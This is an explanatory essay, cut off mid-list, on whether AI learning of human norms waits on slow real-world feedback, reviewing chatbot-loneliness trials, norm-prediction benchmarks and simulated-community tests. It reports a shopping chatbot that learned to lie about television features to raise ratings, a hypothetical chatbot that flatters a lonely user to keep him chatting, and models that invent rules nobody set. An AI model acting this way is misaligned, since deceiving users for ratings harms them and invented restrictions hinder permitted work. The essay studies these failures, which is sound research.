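# Is learning human norms held back by slow real-world feedback?

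## What would it mean for norm learning to wait on the world?

AI systems such as ChatGPT learn what people expect of them from human-written text, from people's ratings of their answers, and from practice. Reading and practice inside a computer are very fast, but some facts about treating people well may take much longer to learn, because they depend on how someone's life turns out or on what a society later accepts. An AI system could then become very good at mathematics, programming or persuasion years before anyone could tell whether its treatment of people had done them good. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with what people want and value, don't yet know whether this lag exists or how large it would be.

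Suppose a chatbot comforts a lonely man every evening. He can rate a reply within seconds, but it takes five years to observe how five years of these conversations affect him, including whether he has more or fewer friends and whether he still calls his sister.

Researchers have measured effects at a few points in that period, and the earlier results are more favorable. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's research magazine, describes experiments in which a single 15-minute talk with a warm, upbeat chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as a talk with another person did. In a two-week experiment with students, which UBC News described in *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), the chatbot eased negative mood, but only the students who had texted another student reported less loneliness at the end. In a larger trial, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce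 Loneliness?*, the economists Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked French adults to hold at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days. Compared with a control group, they grew lonelier and less satisfied with life, and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), who puts the trial's size at 12,365 participants in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reported that those who talked with the AI nevertheless enjoyed the conversations.

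Other results are less clear. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, assigned 981 people to different chatbot voices and kinds of conversation for four weeks and detected no significant effect on loneliness. However, they only compared different ways of using a chatbot. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults for a year. Heavier social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation, but did not significantly predict lower scores on a broader measure of social connection.

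These studies used different chatbots and different people, so time alone may not explain the shift from relief to loneliness. The French trial is stronger evidence because the same people gave the pleasant ratings and later reported loneliness. But it ran for only four weeks, which may not show what would happen over five years. People might tire of the chatbot or come to depend on it.

### Norms, values and capability

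A *norm* is a group's shared standard of what is acceptable, upheld by how members react to breaches. A *sanction* is any reaction that penalises a breach, from silence or avoidance to formal punishment. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) summarises the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which a person follows a social norm because she expects enough others to follow it, to think that she should too, and perhaps to penalise her if she does not. A convention lacks that threat of a penalty, while a person who holds a moral rule follows it whatever others do.

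Many norms are small and local. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a new care home employee, who has to learn unwritten rules about where to walk without disturbing residents, when someone may change the television channel, and how people line up for snacks. Corrections can also be hard to interpret. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) notes that silence, avoidance or exclusion often doesn't show the offender which rule they broke.

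Four abilities need separate names, because an AI system can have one without the others.

- *Norm knowledge* is being able to say correctly what a group approves or disapproves of. A chatbot shows it by answering that most people would think it cruel to mock a widower.
- *Normative competence* is being able to work out a group's unfamiliar norms from its members' behaviour and sanctions, and to adjust to them. The care-home newcomer needs this.
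- *Value competence* is knowing what people's norms and interests require in a situation and reliably acting on it. For the chatbot, that includes judging whether the man needs comfort tonight or a push to ring his sister, and giving the push even if it earns a worse rating.
- *Capability* is what an AI system can get done, whatever the purpose. A persuasive message is a feat of capability whether it sends him to the telephone or keeps him in the chat.

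A language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, acquires all of these through the same few kinds of training. First, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in passages from an enormous body of writing, as the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. Developers then collect human ratings of its answers and train the model to produce more of what raters prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They also use trial and error, in which the model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Trial and error can be extremely fast when a computer does the scoring. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) cites AlphaProof, a mathematics system that started from around a hundred thousand human-made formal proofs and generated a hundred million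 more by working with a proof checker.

No such checker exists for the lonely man's evenings, so human raters judge the answers instead, "in absence of their consequences", as Silver and Sutton put it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows how badly that can go, using a simulated shop where a chatbot advised customers on products. The researchers trained the chatbot on the satisfaction that the simulated customers expressed right after the conversation. Satisfaction rose while the real value of the purchases fell below zero, which on the researchers' scale is worse than buying nothing. The chatbot had learned, for instance, to claim that televisions had a resolution they lacked, and customers gave their sincere ratings before they could find out.

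A rating can also miss an effect because nobody thought to ask about it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, had 625 ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, and the difference persisted two weeks after they resumed using AI. Most participants used these assistants mainly for productivity, and they reported turning to other people for help they would otherwise have sought from the AI. A user's approval of a well-drafted email doesn't account for the conversation he might otherwise have had with a colleague.

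### Volume and delay

A product with many users accumulates user-hours quickly, but that doesn't mean it will soon learn everything. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion. A year has 8,760 hours, so a million user-years (a million people each living one year as users) is 8.76 billion user-hours. Together, 1.2 billion users accumulate that total in about 7.3 hours.

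This volume helps answer some questions. Suppose a harm affects one user in a million each year and doesn't take time to build up. Among 1.2 billion users it would occur about 1,200 times a year, or once every 7.3 hours, and an alert developer could spot it within days. Having many users also makes estimates of small effects more precise.

If the harm appears only after five years of nightly use, it won't occur in the first five years, whether there are a thousand users or a billion. *N* users over *t* years supply *N* × *t* user-years of experience, but no single user has more than *t* years. ChatGPT opened to the public on 30 November 2022, so in early December 2026 nobody has used it for five years. The model has also changed many times since then. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI featured at the same September event, cannot have a five-year record before the autumn of 2031.

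The time between an action and the evidence that shows whether it was good is the *feedback delay*. Part of this delay may be avoidable. *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), the French economists' plan for the trial, is dated 3 January 2026, and the results were in the press by mid-August. A question that needed 28 days to test thus took around seven months to answer in public. Faster recruitment, analysis and writing could have removed much of that time, but not the 28 days. A *serial wait* is time like those 28 days, which must pass in sequence and which more computers, users or simultaneous trials cannot shorten.

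Waits add up when one lesson depends on another. A developer can test ten versions of the evening chatbot at the same time and read all ten results in year five. If those results lead the developer to try an eleventh version, its five-year result comes in year ten.

### Why the knowledge may be slow to come

A long delay has at least three possible causes, and more computing power helps with them to very different degrees.

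The evidence may already exist but be scattered or unrecorded. Every resident could spot a breach of the care-home rules, for example, but no document lists those rules. Leibo and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, call norms implicit when people cannot put them into words in any standard way but can still judge particular breaches and usually agree. Computing power helps a great deal if the evidence is in transcripts or archives that a model can search. If nothing has been recorded, somebody has to go and look, or the AI system has to take part and watch how people react. That takes access and permission, but it can happen in a thousand care homes at once, so the serial wait may be short. Changing norms are a harder problem. Wynn and colleagues argue that norms change too fast, and differ too much between communities,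 for a model's initial training to keep up.

The outcome may also not have happened yet. No record exists of the lonely man's fifth year, and computing power cannot produce one. It may help predict how that year will go, either by simulation or from a *proxy outcome*, an early measurement that stands in for a later one. The number of dinners eaten alone after a month might be a good proxy for isolation after five years, but we can only know whether it is if someone has followed similar people for long enough at least once.

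Some questions of acceptable conduct are also *unsettled norms*, meaning that a society has not yet formed a shared standard on them. Examples are whether a chatbot may tell a lonely man that it loves him, and whether it should end the conversation when he has been talking for four hours. Even perfect records of the present would not contain the answers. A powerful model could forecast how the argument over such a question will go, but it could also join the argument, and its forecast would then influence the argument's course.

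All of these apply to the evening chatbot. Its developer may not know what the man's friends have noticed and cannot yet know how he will fare, and there is no agreed rule on how much affection a machine may show him.

### Amodei's limiting factors

Others have met the same problem in science. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, took it up in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024 about what very powerful AI could achieve in five to ten years. He borrowed a thought from economics: an air force that is short of planes gains little from more pilots. In the same way, extra intelligence gains little where something else is in short supply. His list of what that might be includes

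- the speed of the outside world, since cells, animals and people run at their own pace and many experiments must follow one another;
- the need for data, without which clever particle physicists cannot choose between their theories;
- intrinsic complexity, as in chaotic systems that no amount of computing can predict far ahead;
- constraints from humans, such as laws, clinical-trial rules and people's unwillingness to change their habits.

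He adds the laws of physics as a starker version of the first item. In a footnote, he says these limits also apply to learning, because the physical world determines how fast it can happen. Another footnote gives what may be the best example of a serial wait. Even if AI had doubled the human lifespan within his five-to-ten-year timeframe, people might not know it yet.

Amodei thinks these limits hold intelligence back badly at first, but that it increasingly finds ways around them, for instance by inventing laboratory methods for learning what once required live animals. He rejects both the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world in days and the idea that real-world data and social factors would leave it with little to add. The limits on learning norms from scattered evidence could loosen in the same way. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson suggested to Amodei that companies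 such as Walmart and Uber may already understand consumers better than any decentralised process could, which would weaken Friedrich Hayek's argument that local knowledge stays with the people on the spot.

Amodei was writing mostly about medicine, economics and government, and one item on his list, constraints from humans, applies differently to norms. In drug development, slow committees and patients delay the cure, so a better trial system is pure gain. But when a society is working out what chatbots may say to lonely people, the norm comes from the slow arguing itself. Speeding up the arguing may therefore produce a different norm.

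### What would count as evidence

Slow feedback can hold back value competence only under two testable conditions. Some fact that arrives late must matter to how an AI system should act, and no earlier evidence can be a good enough substitute for it.

Replacement is the easier one to check. Someone could give a model only what was in print before January 2026, describe the French trial, and ask for the result. The case for a bottleneck weakens if models repeatedly get such results right, for trials lasting years as well as weeks, because waiting would then mostly confirm what they could already have worked out. It gets stronger if the forecasts stay poor as models grow more capable. Liang and colleagues provide some evidence against a bottleneck. They fixed their shopping chatbot without waiting for anybody to regret a purchase, by showing the evaluator a simulated outcome before asking for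 a rating, and real value then rose along with satisfaction. But whether a television met the customer's needs could be read from a table of its features, and no such table exists for how someone's evenings will go over five years.

It is more debatable whether the late facts matter. People comfort their friends without evidence from a five-year trial, and mostly do it tolerably well. A chatbot that knew the long-run effects were uncertain could do something similar by being kind and nudging the man towards company. If that caution is enough, missing outcomes don't prevent value competence. But people have a very long experience of friendship and almost none of nightly conversation with a machine, so a rule that looks cautious today could turn out to be harmful. Discovering such harms years later, despite honest early testing, would be the best evidence that norm learning has to wait for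 real-world outcomes.

Some failures would not be evidence for either side until somebody had found their cause. In the simulated communities that Li and colleagues built, every breach of a hidden rule drew an immediate and visible sanction, yet the best language model they tested still broke the rule or left its task unfinished in nearly half of the test episodes. The feedback could not have been faster, so the weakness lay in how the model used it. Five more years of data would also not fix a chatbot that can explain exactly why the man should ring his sister but flatters him into staying because flattery earns good ratings.

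## How much do AI systems already know about human norms from text?

Language models have learned a great deal about human norms from text alone. The clearest measurements concern everyday behaviour in the United States. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict how appropriate Americans would find behaviour such as crying on a bus, taking a selfie in church or flirting at a job interview. GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, came closer to the average answer of the 555 people surveyed than any of those people did.

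### How the researchers scored people and models

The 555 scenarios combine each of 37 behaviours, such as whistling and playing cards, with each of 15 situations, such as an elevator and a family dinner. In January 2023 each participant rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The average rating for a scenario counted as the right answer. In 2025 the researchers described the same scale to each model and asked it to estimate the average rating that US respondents would give. They asked five times per scenario and averaged the replies.

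The score is the average distance from the right answers, so lower is better. Here is an invented example with three scenarios, one person and one model.

| Scenario | Group average | Person's rating | Person's error | Model's estimate | Model's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humming in a library | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Eating on a bus | 5.0 | 7 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 0.6 |
| Singing at a birthday party | 8.0 | 9 | 1.0 | 7.7 | 0.3 |
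| **Average error** | | | **1.67** | | **0.50** |

The researchers compared each model with every participant and counted how many participants it beat. Since participants could only answer in whole numbers, the researchers also rounded the models' estimates and scored them again.

| Model | Participants beaten, with decimals | Participants beaten, rounded | Average error, with decimals | Average error, rounded |
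|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 100% | 99.6% | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.5% | 98.7% | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 97.8% | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.0% | 96.0% | 0.87 | 0.95 |

The paper's abstract mixes the two scorings, using the unrounded one for GPT-4.5's 100% and the rounded one for the other three models. With rounded scoring, GPT-4.5 still beat 553 of the 555 participants. Newer models weren't always better. GPT-5's estimates correlated slightly more strongly with the human averages than GPT-4.5's did, but were further from them.

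### Why predicting an average favours a model

Participants said how appropriate they found a behaviour, while the models estimated what a group would say. Strimling and colleagues defend comparing the two by arguing that someone who calls a behaviour inappropriate is reporting a shared standard more than a personal taste. That seems right for fighting in church, where almost everyone agrees, but it is less convincing where people differ.

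Suppose half of all passengers rate eating on a bus at 3 and the other half rate it at 7. The average is 5, so every passenger who answers honestly is off by 2 points. A model that answers 5 gets a perfect score, although no passenger rated it 5.

The average for a typical scenario had a standard error of 0.32 points and rested on about 40 ratings, so individual ratings had a standard deviation of roughly 0.32 × √40, or 2 points. If they followed a bell curve, the typical participant would miss the average by about 1.6 points without having misunderstood anything. Averaging the ratings of *n* people divides that error by √*n*, so six randomly chosen participants would together miss by about 0.66. GPT-4.5, the best model on this test, missed by 0.68, which makes it about as accurate as the mean rating of six Americans. No single American could match that, but it isn't a superhuman understanding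 of manners.

A model can act like a small crowd because a very large number of people wrote its training text. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* borrows other researchers' description of language models as a "distilled form of crowdsourcing". It assumes that the more often people in the training data endorse a statement, the more likely a model is to accept it. Under that assumption, individual quirks partly cancel out, much as they do in a survey average.

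The blog post *LLM knowledge of social norms* (2025) argues that the test is rigged in favour of humans, because what humans typically say defines the right answers. The test also favours humans in another sense, because a model could get no credit for understanding good manners better than the public does. It measures knowledge of common opinion, not whether a model acts on that knowledge.

A 2026 follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, made the comparison fairer. It used the same 555 scenarios but asked 320 people to estimate the population's average answer, as the six models did. The models still clearly outperformed the average person. Many people gave extreme right-or-wrong answers even when asked what others would say on average.

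### Errors that models share

Averaging the 320 people's estimates improved them a lot because different people made different mistakes, but averaging the models' estimates helped little because the models tended to make the same ones. Combining people and models worked much better than using either alone. *Wisdom from Diversity* found a similar pattern when people and models judged bias in headlines. Adding more models to a group soon stopped helping, while adding more people continued to help, and mixed groups eventually did better than groups of only people or only models.

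The correlations between models' errors in the 2025 study give a rough idea of why adding more models helps so little. Strimling and colleagues found correlations from 0.29 to 0.60 between pairs of models, with an average of about 0.49. If *n* models have errors of equal size and a correlation of *ρ*, averaging them multiplies the error by √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*). At the average correlation, four models would reduce the error to about 0.79 of a single model's, and no number of models would reduce it below about 0.70. Averaging four people with unrelated errors would halve the error, and averaging a hundred would cut it to a tenth.

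Some of the shared mistakes are easy to understand in hindsight. All four models rated mumbling at the movies 2 to 3 points too low. The researchers suggest that mumbling is generally frowned upon, but in a cinema it is the considerate way to talk. All four also rated kissing at the movies too high, perhaps because films and novels often include such kisses but rarely mention the people sitting nearby. Three of the four rated reading in church much less acceptable than people did, possibly because people had hymns and scripture in mind, while GPT-5 rated it too high.

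These errors limit what another model can learn from training on similar text. But they can be corrected without a long wait, because people who know the norms can answer a questionnaire now. The original 555 respondents did so within a month.

### Reading about other people's feedback

An AI system has no body, friends or reputation to lose, but it can still learn from text that people shouldn't whistle in an elevator, because some people who whistled in one, or stood next to someone who did, have written about it. If a woman takes a phone call in a cinema, gets angry looks and complains about it online, a model can learn the norm from her post without anyone else having to go through the same embarrassment.

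People write a great deal about how they and others behave. Social Chemistry 101, a collection of social rules that researchers often use to test models, draws on an advice column, short stories and two Reddit forums, one for confessions and one where people ask whether they behaved badly. Much of this writing describes what someone did, how others reacted and what somebody thought of both. It can also include feedback that took decades to arrive, as when a widow writes about what she regrets in a forty-year marriage, and a reader can learn from that without waiting forty years.

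This also helps explain how models can predict norms that nobody has stated. Probably no etiquette guide covers doing a jigsaw puzzle in an elevator, one of the 555 scenarios, but many passages describe people blocking doorways, spreading out their belongings and being in the way. A model that has learned from these passages can make a reasonable guess about the puzzle.

People write about some events more than others. They are more likely to describe a quarrel over a phone call than an evening when someone's phone rang and everyone ignored it. A model that learns from text could therefore know a norm and still have a distorted idea of how people enforce it.

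### Predicting punishment where people would do nothing

Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) found such a distortion in *Beyond Right and Wrong*. They built NormReact, a set of 450 norm violations in American life, such as a coworker taking credit for someone else's work. They asked 871 people and six models how the offender's family and close friends, more distant acquaintances, and strangers would react.

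People in the study evidently thought that close friends and family had more freedom to speak up than strangers did. They expected close friends and family to do nothing in 22% of cases, compared with 38% for acquaintances and 60% for strangers. They expected direct confrontation in 35% of cases for close friends and family and 8% for strangers.

The models predicted sanctions too often where people expected inaction. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, overpredicted gossip among acquaintances by up to 66%. The leading commercial models did predict inaction more often for strangers. Even so, the six models' average score (where 1 is perfect) for predicting whether anyone would impose a sanction fell from about 0.8 for close ties to 0.48 for strangers. When asked what observers *should* do rather than what they *would* do, models tended to replace gossip with confrontation, while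 people still favoured restraint.

This is a serious gap in norm knowledge, because a norm consists partly of how a group's members react when someone breaks it. Someone who asks a chatbot how his colleagues will react to a mistake could end up expecting far more anger than he will face. The bias may be even larger than measured, because people themselves tend to overestimate how harshly others will react.

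It is less clear that text is to blame. Rai and colleagues mention three possible causes: training data that overrepresents outrage, later training that rewards decisive answers, and safety policies that encourage condemnation. They only tested models that had been through the later training, so they could not separate these causes. If the later training is at fault, developers could correct it without learning anything new about people.

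### Other countries and other groups

All the results so far come from one country, which produces a huge amount of text. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues made a much harder test possible by surveying 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 scenarios for *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025). Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling then asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to predict the average ratings in each society for *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026).

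Within each society, the models still distinguished acceptable from unacceptable behaviour well, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.87. But a model could achieve much of that by giving the same sensible answers for every society, since many judgments are similar everywhere. The models were bad at predicting the differences between societies. Their estimates varied between societies less than half as much as the real ratings did. Roughly speaking, the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of societies for a typical scenario was only 0.23 to 0.33.

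The comparison with individuals was also very different from the American one. Averaged over the 90 societies, the models beat between 46% and 82% of respondents, depending on the model. In the society where it did worst, each model beat between 2% and 17% of respondents.

GPT-5's errors fit the idea that text preserves what people find worth discussing. The model was fairly good at telling which societies object more to kissing (a correlation of 0.62) and flirting (0.58), but could barely do so for reading a newspaper (0.11) or talking (0.07). People argue about kissing in public but seldom about reading a newspaper there. The researchers offer this explanation tentatively because they compared only 15 behaviours.

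The models may have learned more about norms than their answers showed. Asking in the local language instead of English removed between 22% and 69% of the shortfall in variation, although the added variation didn't always match the real differences. Eriksson and colleagues could not tell how much of the problem came from missing knowledge and how much from poor elicitation. The survey relied heavily on students, but asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its accuracy. When the prompt named no society, the models' answers most resembled their own estimates for the United States and a few other English-speaking countries. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes a related bias in broader moral values, with models overestimating the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimating those of others.

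A national average can hide similar differences within a country. In *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025) asked 11 models what share of people would agree with each of 400 rules of thumb, and compared the answers with those of 100 American annotators. Nine of the models were closest to the 18 to 29 age group, and all 11 were closest to people who had never married and to people without children. With so few annotators, some of the groups must have been small, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. Still, the results suggest that a model's estimate of what most people think may be a poorer guide to the views of older people, parents and people who have married.

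Even within the United States, the scenarios are familiar. They include fiddling with a phone at a family dinner, which people have complained about for years, but not less familiar behavior, such as telling a machine about family dinner every night. Accuracy on the familiar cases is weak evidence of how well an AI system knows norms that are missing from its training text, which it would have to learn by taking part or by asking.

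### Norms that have changed

Text also goes out of date. The survey of 90 societies repeated many questions from a 2000–2003 survey. In the twenty years between the two, everyday norms became more permissive overall, but stricter about the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour.

Eriksson and colleagues asked the four models to estimate ratings for the present and for 2003, across the 26 societies and 120 scenarios that both surveys covered. Guessing that every norm had loosened would have given the right direction of change for 56% of the scenarios. GPT-5 was right for 52%, Claude Opus 4.6 for 50% and GPT-5.4 for 46%. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than that guess, at 65%, and its estimates moved by only about a quarter of a point for every point of real change.

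Ten of the scenarios involved listening to music on headphones, which became ordinary in many places during that period. Without those ten, the correlation between GPT-5's estimated changes and the real ones fell from 0.24 to roughly zero. The spread of headphones was easy to notice and people wrote about it, while a slow shift in how people feel about arguing in public leaves much less of a record.

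The measured changes are imperfect, because the two surveys questioned different people and differed somewhat in method. A model could also be wrong about 2003 but right about today. Still, other tests also suggest that models track changes in attitudes only weakly. *ChronoCulture* (2026) compared six models' predictions with survey answers from different years in 72 countries. The models could often predict a country's attitudes at one point in time, but their predictions varied too little between years, and naming the year in the question didn't reliably help.

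*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) reports somewhat better results for broad national values. Models typically agreed with the World Values Survey on the direction of change in 71% to 89% of comparisons, depending on the model. However, none reproduced the full amount of change, and all of them overestimated it in four countries where little had changed. The models seem to have relied more on a general expectation that societies modernise than on knowledge of what happened in each country.

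These results on past change don't show how well a model can predict norms that change after its training data ends, which is harder. The weak results are a reason to expect poor extrapolation. A direct test would leave a model unchanged, survey people again some years later, and check whether its errors had grown most on the norms that had changed. In practice, a developer wouldn't have to rely on extrapolation, because a model can read newer text through a search tool and new surveys can supply what people haven't written down. The unavoidable delay is the time a norm takes to change plus the time someone takes to record it.

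### What needs no new waiting

AI systems mostly don't need to wait for real-world feedback to learn settled, widely shared norms in familiar American situations, such as not shouting in church. People have already broken these norms, faced the reactions and written about them, and models can predict the resulting consensus better than nearly any individual.

Researchers need more evidence about how norms differ between societies and groups, and about when people let a breach pass. But people already know these facts, and researchers could ask them. Fieldwork for the 90-society survey ran at 125 sites and took ten and a half months, from July 2023 to the end of May 2024. With more sites and more money, a survey like that could be completed faster. Researchers could also use a similar survey to find out what people today think of a man who confides in a chatbot every evening.

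## Can AI systems learn an unfamiliar group's norms by taking part?

So far, AI systems only sometimes learn an unfamiliar group's norms by taking part. The main evidence comes from NormGym, a set of simulated communities that Li and colleagues described in November 2026. The best language model tested there failed nearly half of its trials.

NormGym measures normative competence, which NormGym researcher Gillian Hadfield and two colleagues describe as a sequence of steps. Suppose a new care home employee sits in a chair by the window and the room goes quiet. She has to notice that the silence is a reaction and connect it with the chair instead of her shoes or her greeting. Next time she has to sit somewhere else, and eventually she should show mild disapproval when another person takes that chair.

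### Rules that no model could have read about

Researchers test this ability with *silly rules*, which *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) defines as rules that can be broken without doing direct material harm to anyone. In this sense, a speed limit is an important rule and a dress code is a silly one, even though people may care about the dress code just as much.

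Their main example comes from ethnographers' work with the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend at least four hours a day making and repairing arrows. On nine foraging trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used nine. They smoke every part of an arrow, including the feathers, and use only dark feathers. An AI system that watched them to learn arrow-making might sensibly leave out the smoked feathers and so break a rule. The other villagers mock the one man who makes his arrows too long and decorates them with bright feathers, and he doesn't socialise with them.

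Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also offer an explanation for why groups have such rules. In their simulation, belonging to a group was worthwhile only if enough members punished rule-breakers, and members learned how many did so by watching one another. Silly rules gave them extra chances to watch with nothing at stake. If nine out of ten interactions involve silly rules, a member sees how ten bystanders react for every interaction that matters, which cuts the random error in her estimate by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. When showing a willingness to punish was only a small burden, groups with many silly rules were better at surviving unfounded scares about enforcement, and they broke up faster when enforcement really had collapsed. When the burden was larger, the groups with the most silly rules fell apart quickly. If the simulation is right, silly rules are partly a way for people to get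 faster feedback about each other.

Raphael Köster and colleagues reported in 2022 that silly rules, or "spurious" norms, helped artificial agents learn to comply with rules and enforce them. Silly rules are also useful to experimenters because a model that follows one must have learned it during the experiment.

### Two hundred steps in a café

NormGym is a simple world of squares, laid out as a café, a library, a pharmacy or one of seven other places. A language model controls a newcomer, who has to do something like take a seat and then leave. The community has six to ten members including the newcomer, and a conventional planning program controls the others. One of 50 hidden norms applies to everyone. Some examples are:

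- everyone must leave through the left door;
- nobody may move on odd-numbered turns;
- the queue at the counter must bend to the left;
- people in orange shirts leave through the left door, people in green through the bottom one and people in blue through the right one.

An agent is physically able to break the norm, but a red cross visible to everyone then appears on it for one turn. If the newcomer breaks the norm, it also loses 20 points, as much as it gains from reaching both of its goals. At least one of the other agents ignores the norm, so the newcomer can also learn from the penalties other agents receive.

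The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café. After each step, the model records its best guess at the norm. The researchers then freeze the final guess and test the model in new episodes, three in the café and three in a place it hasn't seen. They arrange these tests so that the shortest route always breaks the norm. If the bottom door is forbidden, for instance, the newcomer has to sit beside it before leaving. A trial counts as a success only if the newcomer reaches both goals without ever breaking the norm.

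| | Success in the café | Success in a new place |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best person on each of 25 norms | 88.0% | 88.0% |

Four smaller models that anyone can download never got above 4%.

Most of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures came from not having worked out the norm. Its success rate more than doubled when the researchers told it the norm, which suggests that obeying a known norm wasn't the main difficulty. Moving around the café wasn't the difficulty either, since Claude Opus 5 scored 95.7% for reaching its goals when breaches didn't count. What the models did learn carried over fairly well to places with a different layout.

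The human figure counts only the best result on each norm. Fifty people tried two norms each, so about four people attempted each of the 25 norms. If each person had an independent 41% chance of passing, at least one of the four would pass 88% of the time. A typical person could therefore have done worse than Claude Opus 5, or much better. Li and colleagues intended the figure only to show that people can solve the tasks, which it does.

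They also tried trial and error, training small neural networks from scratch on one norm at a time. Each network practiced for a million steps, 5,000 times as many as the language models had. The better of the two designs succeeded in 12.7% of the café tests. Without penalties, the networks almost always reached their goals but kept breaking the norms. With penalties, they waited on more than half of their turns, and in about a fifth of the tests they only waited, apparently because they had learned that moving could be penalized but not which moves to avoid.

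### What the models learned from

The stronger models' guesses improved quickly during the first 50 steps and then mostly stopped improving, well short of the right answer. The models kept breaking norms and getting penalties for the remaining 150 steps, so they still had new evidence to learn from.

The AI systems learned most from their own penalties, less from other agents' penalties, and almost nothing from watching others behave correctly. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly guessed that nobody was allowed to move within six squares of someone from another group. Between steps 40 and 96, other agents made 173 such moves without a penalty. The model changed its guess only when it was penalized for one of its own moves. People who took the test said they mainly watched others or used both kinds of evidence equally.

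Part of this weakness may come from how the test presented the evidence. The prompt described a model's own penalties in words but showed other agents' penalties only as crosses in a picture. The model's memory covered the last ten steps, plus up to five earlier steps on which it had been penalized itself. It kept no similar record of other agents' penalties. A better memory might therefore help, but memory limits can't fully explain the 173 moves. Every breach in NormGym draws a cross, so any one of those moves was enough to refute the guess.

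Models also made up rules. Li and colleagues split each final guess into separate rules and found that 43% of those from Claude Opus 5 were spurious, meaning they were neither part of the true norm nor implied by it. In one case the model correctly described a queue that bent to the left, then added an exit route and several no-go areas that didn't exist. Claude Opus 5 still had the highest success rate, so these additions can't have hindered it very often. They could be a nuisance in a care home, where a robot might learn to queue properly but also needlessly avoid one of the corridors.

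Training helped a little. The researchers trained a small model that had never succeeded, with four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. The best of four training methods, which combined choosing a permitted move with judging whether someone else's move broke the norm, raised its success rate to 13.7% (seven of 51 trials). The model got much better at the exercises themselves, but still hardly changed its guesses after watching others. It is tiny by current standards, so these results are weak evidence of what the same training would do for a leading model.

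### A debate group that stops answering

*Reading the Room* (Wynn et al., October 2026) uses a much vaguer sanction. A newcomer joins two other language models to discuss difficult multiple-choice questions. If its message follows the group's hidden norm, the others share their answers and reasoning, which improves the newcomer's own answers a lot. If not, they reply only "No response." The 48 norms include adding a smiley face, writing exactly three paragraphs and replacing the word "and" with "drendal". The newcomer mostly watches at first, then takes part more and more over 50 questions.

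Models that simply remembered their last ten discussions largely failed to follow the norms, even when the newcomer was a version of Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model than the small one usually used. But the newcomer was told only to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if others stopped engaging, with no mention of norms. In NormGym, the model was told that a social norm might apply and asked to infer it. Real newcomers seldom get that hint, so noticing that there is a norm to look for is arguably part of the skill.

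The researchers then added a helper, a second model that studied earlier discussions and edited the newcomer's messages before it sent them. This worked much better, and with Gemma 4 31B as the helper, messages followed the norm about 69% of the time on average. Results depended heavily on the norm. Adding a tick symbol was easy, but using the word "true" exactly twice almost never worked. Some of these failures may come more from trouble counting words than from misunderstanding the group.

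Wynn and colleagues gave individual insiders irrelevant quirks that nobody enforced, such as using a star symbol or the made-up word "velmish". More troublingly, the better a helper was at following the real norm, the more it copied these quirks. One helper correctly worked out that messages needed a lightning bolt, but decided that they also needed a star, the word "side" and "velmish".

Copying everything is a reasonable strategy if it has no downside and you can't tell which part matters. To add a downside, the researchers limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave the insiders long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. Newcomers kept copying and ran out of room, and both their answers and their norm-following got much worse. With Gemma 4 31B, both measures fell by more than half.

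GPT-5.6 Sol did much better on a similar test in NormGym. Li and colleagues took eight norms that the model had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still succeeded every time on six norms, and it never mistook the habit for the norm. It did worse on the two norms that forbade using a door. In one of those cases, it inferred from the pauses that there were rules about queueing and giving way.

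Several differences could explain why one test found so much copying and the other so little:

- GPT-5.6 Sol is far more capable than the helpers in the debates.
- Li and colleagues tested only norms that the model had already mastered, which makes confusion less likely.
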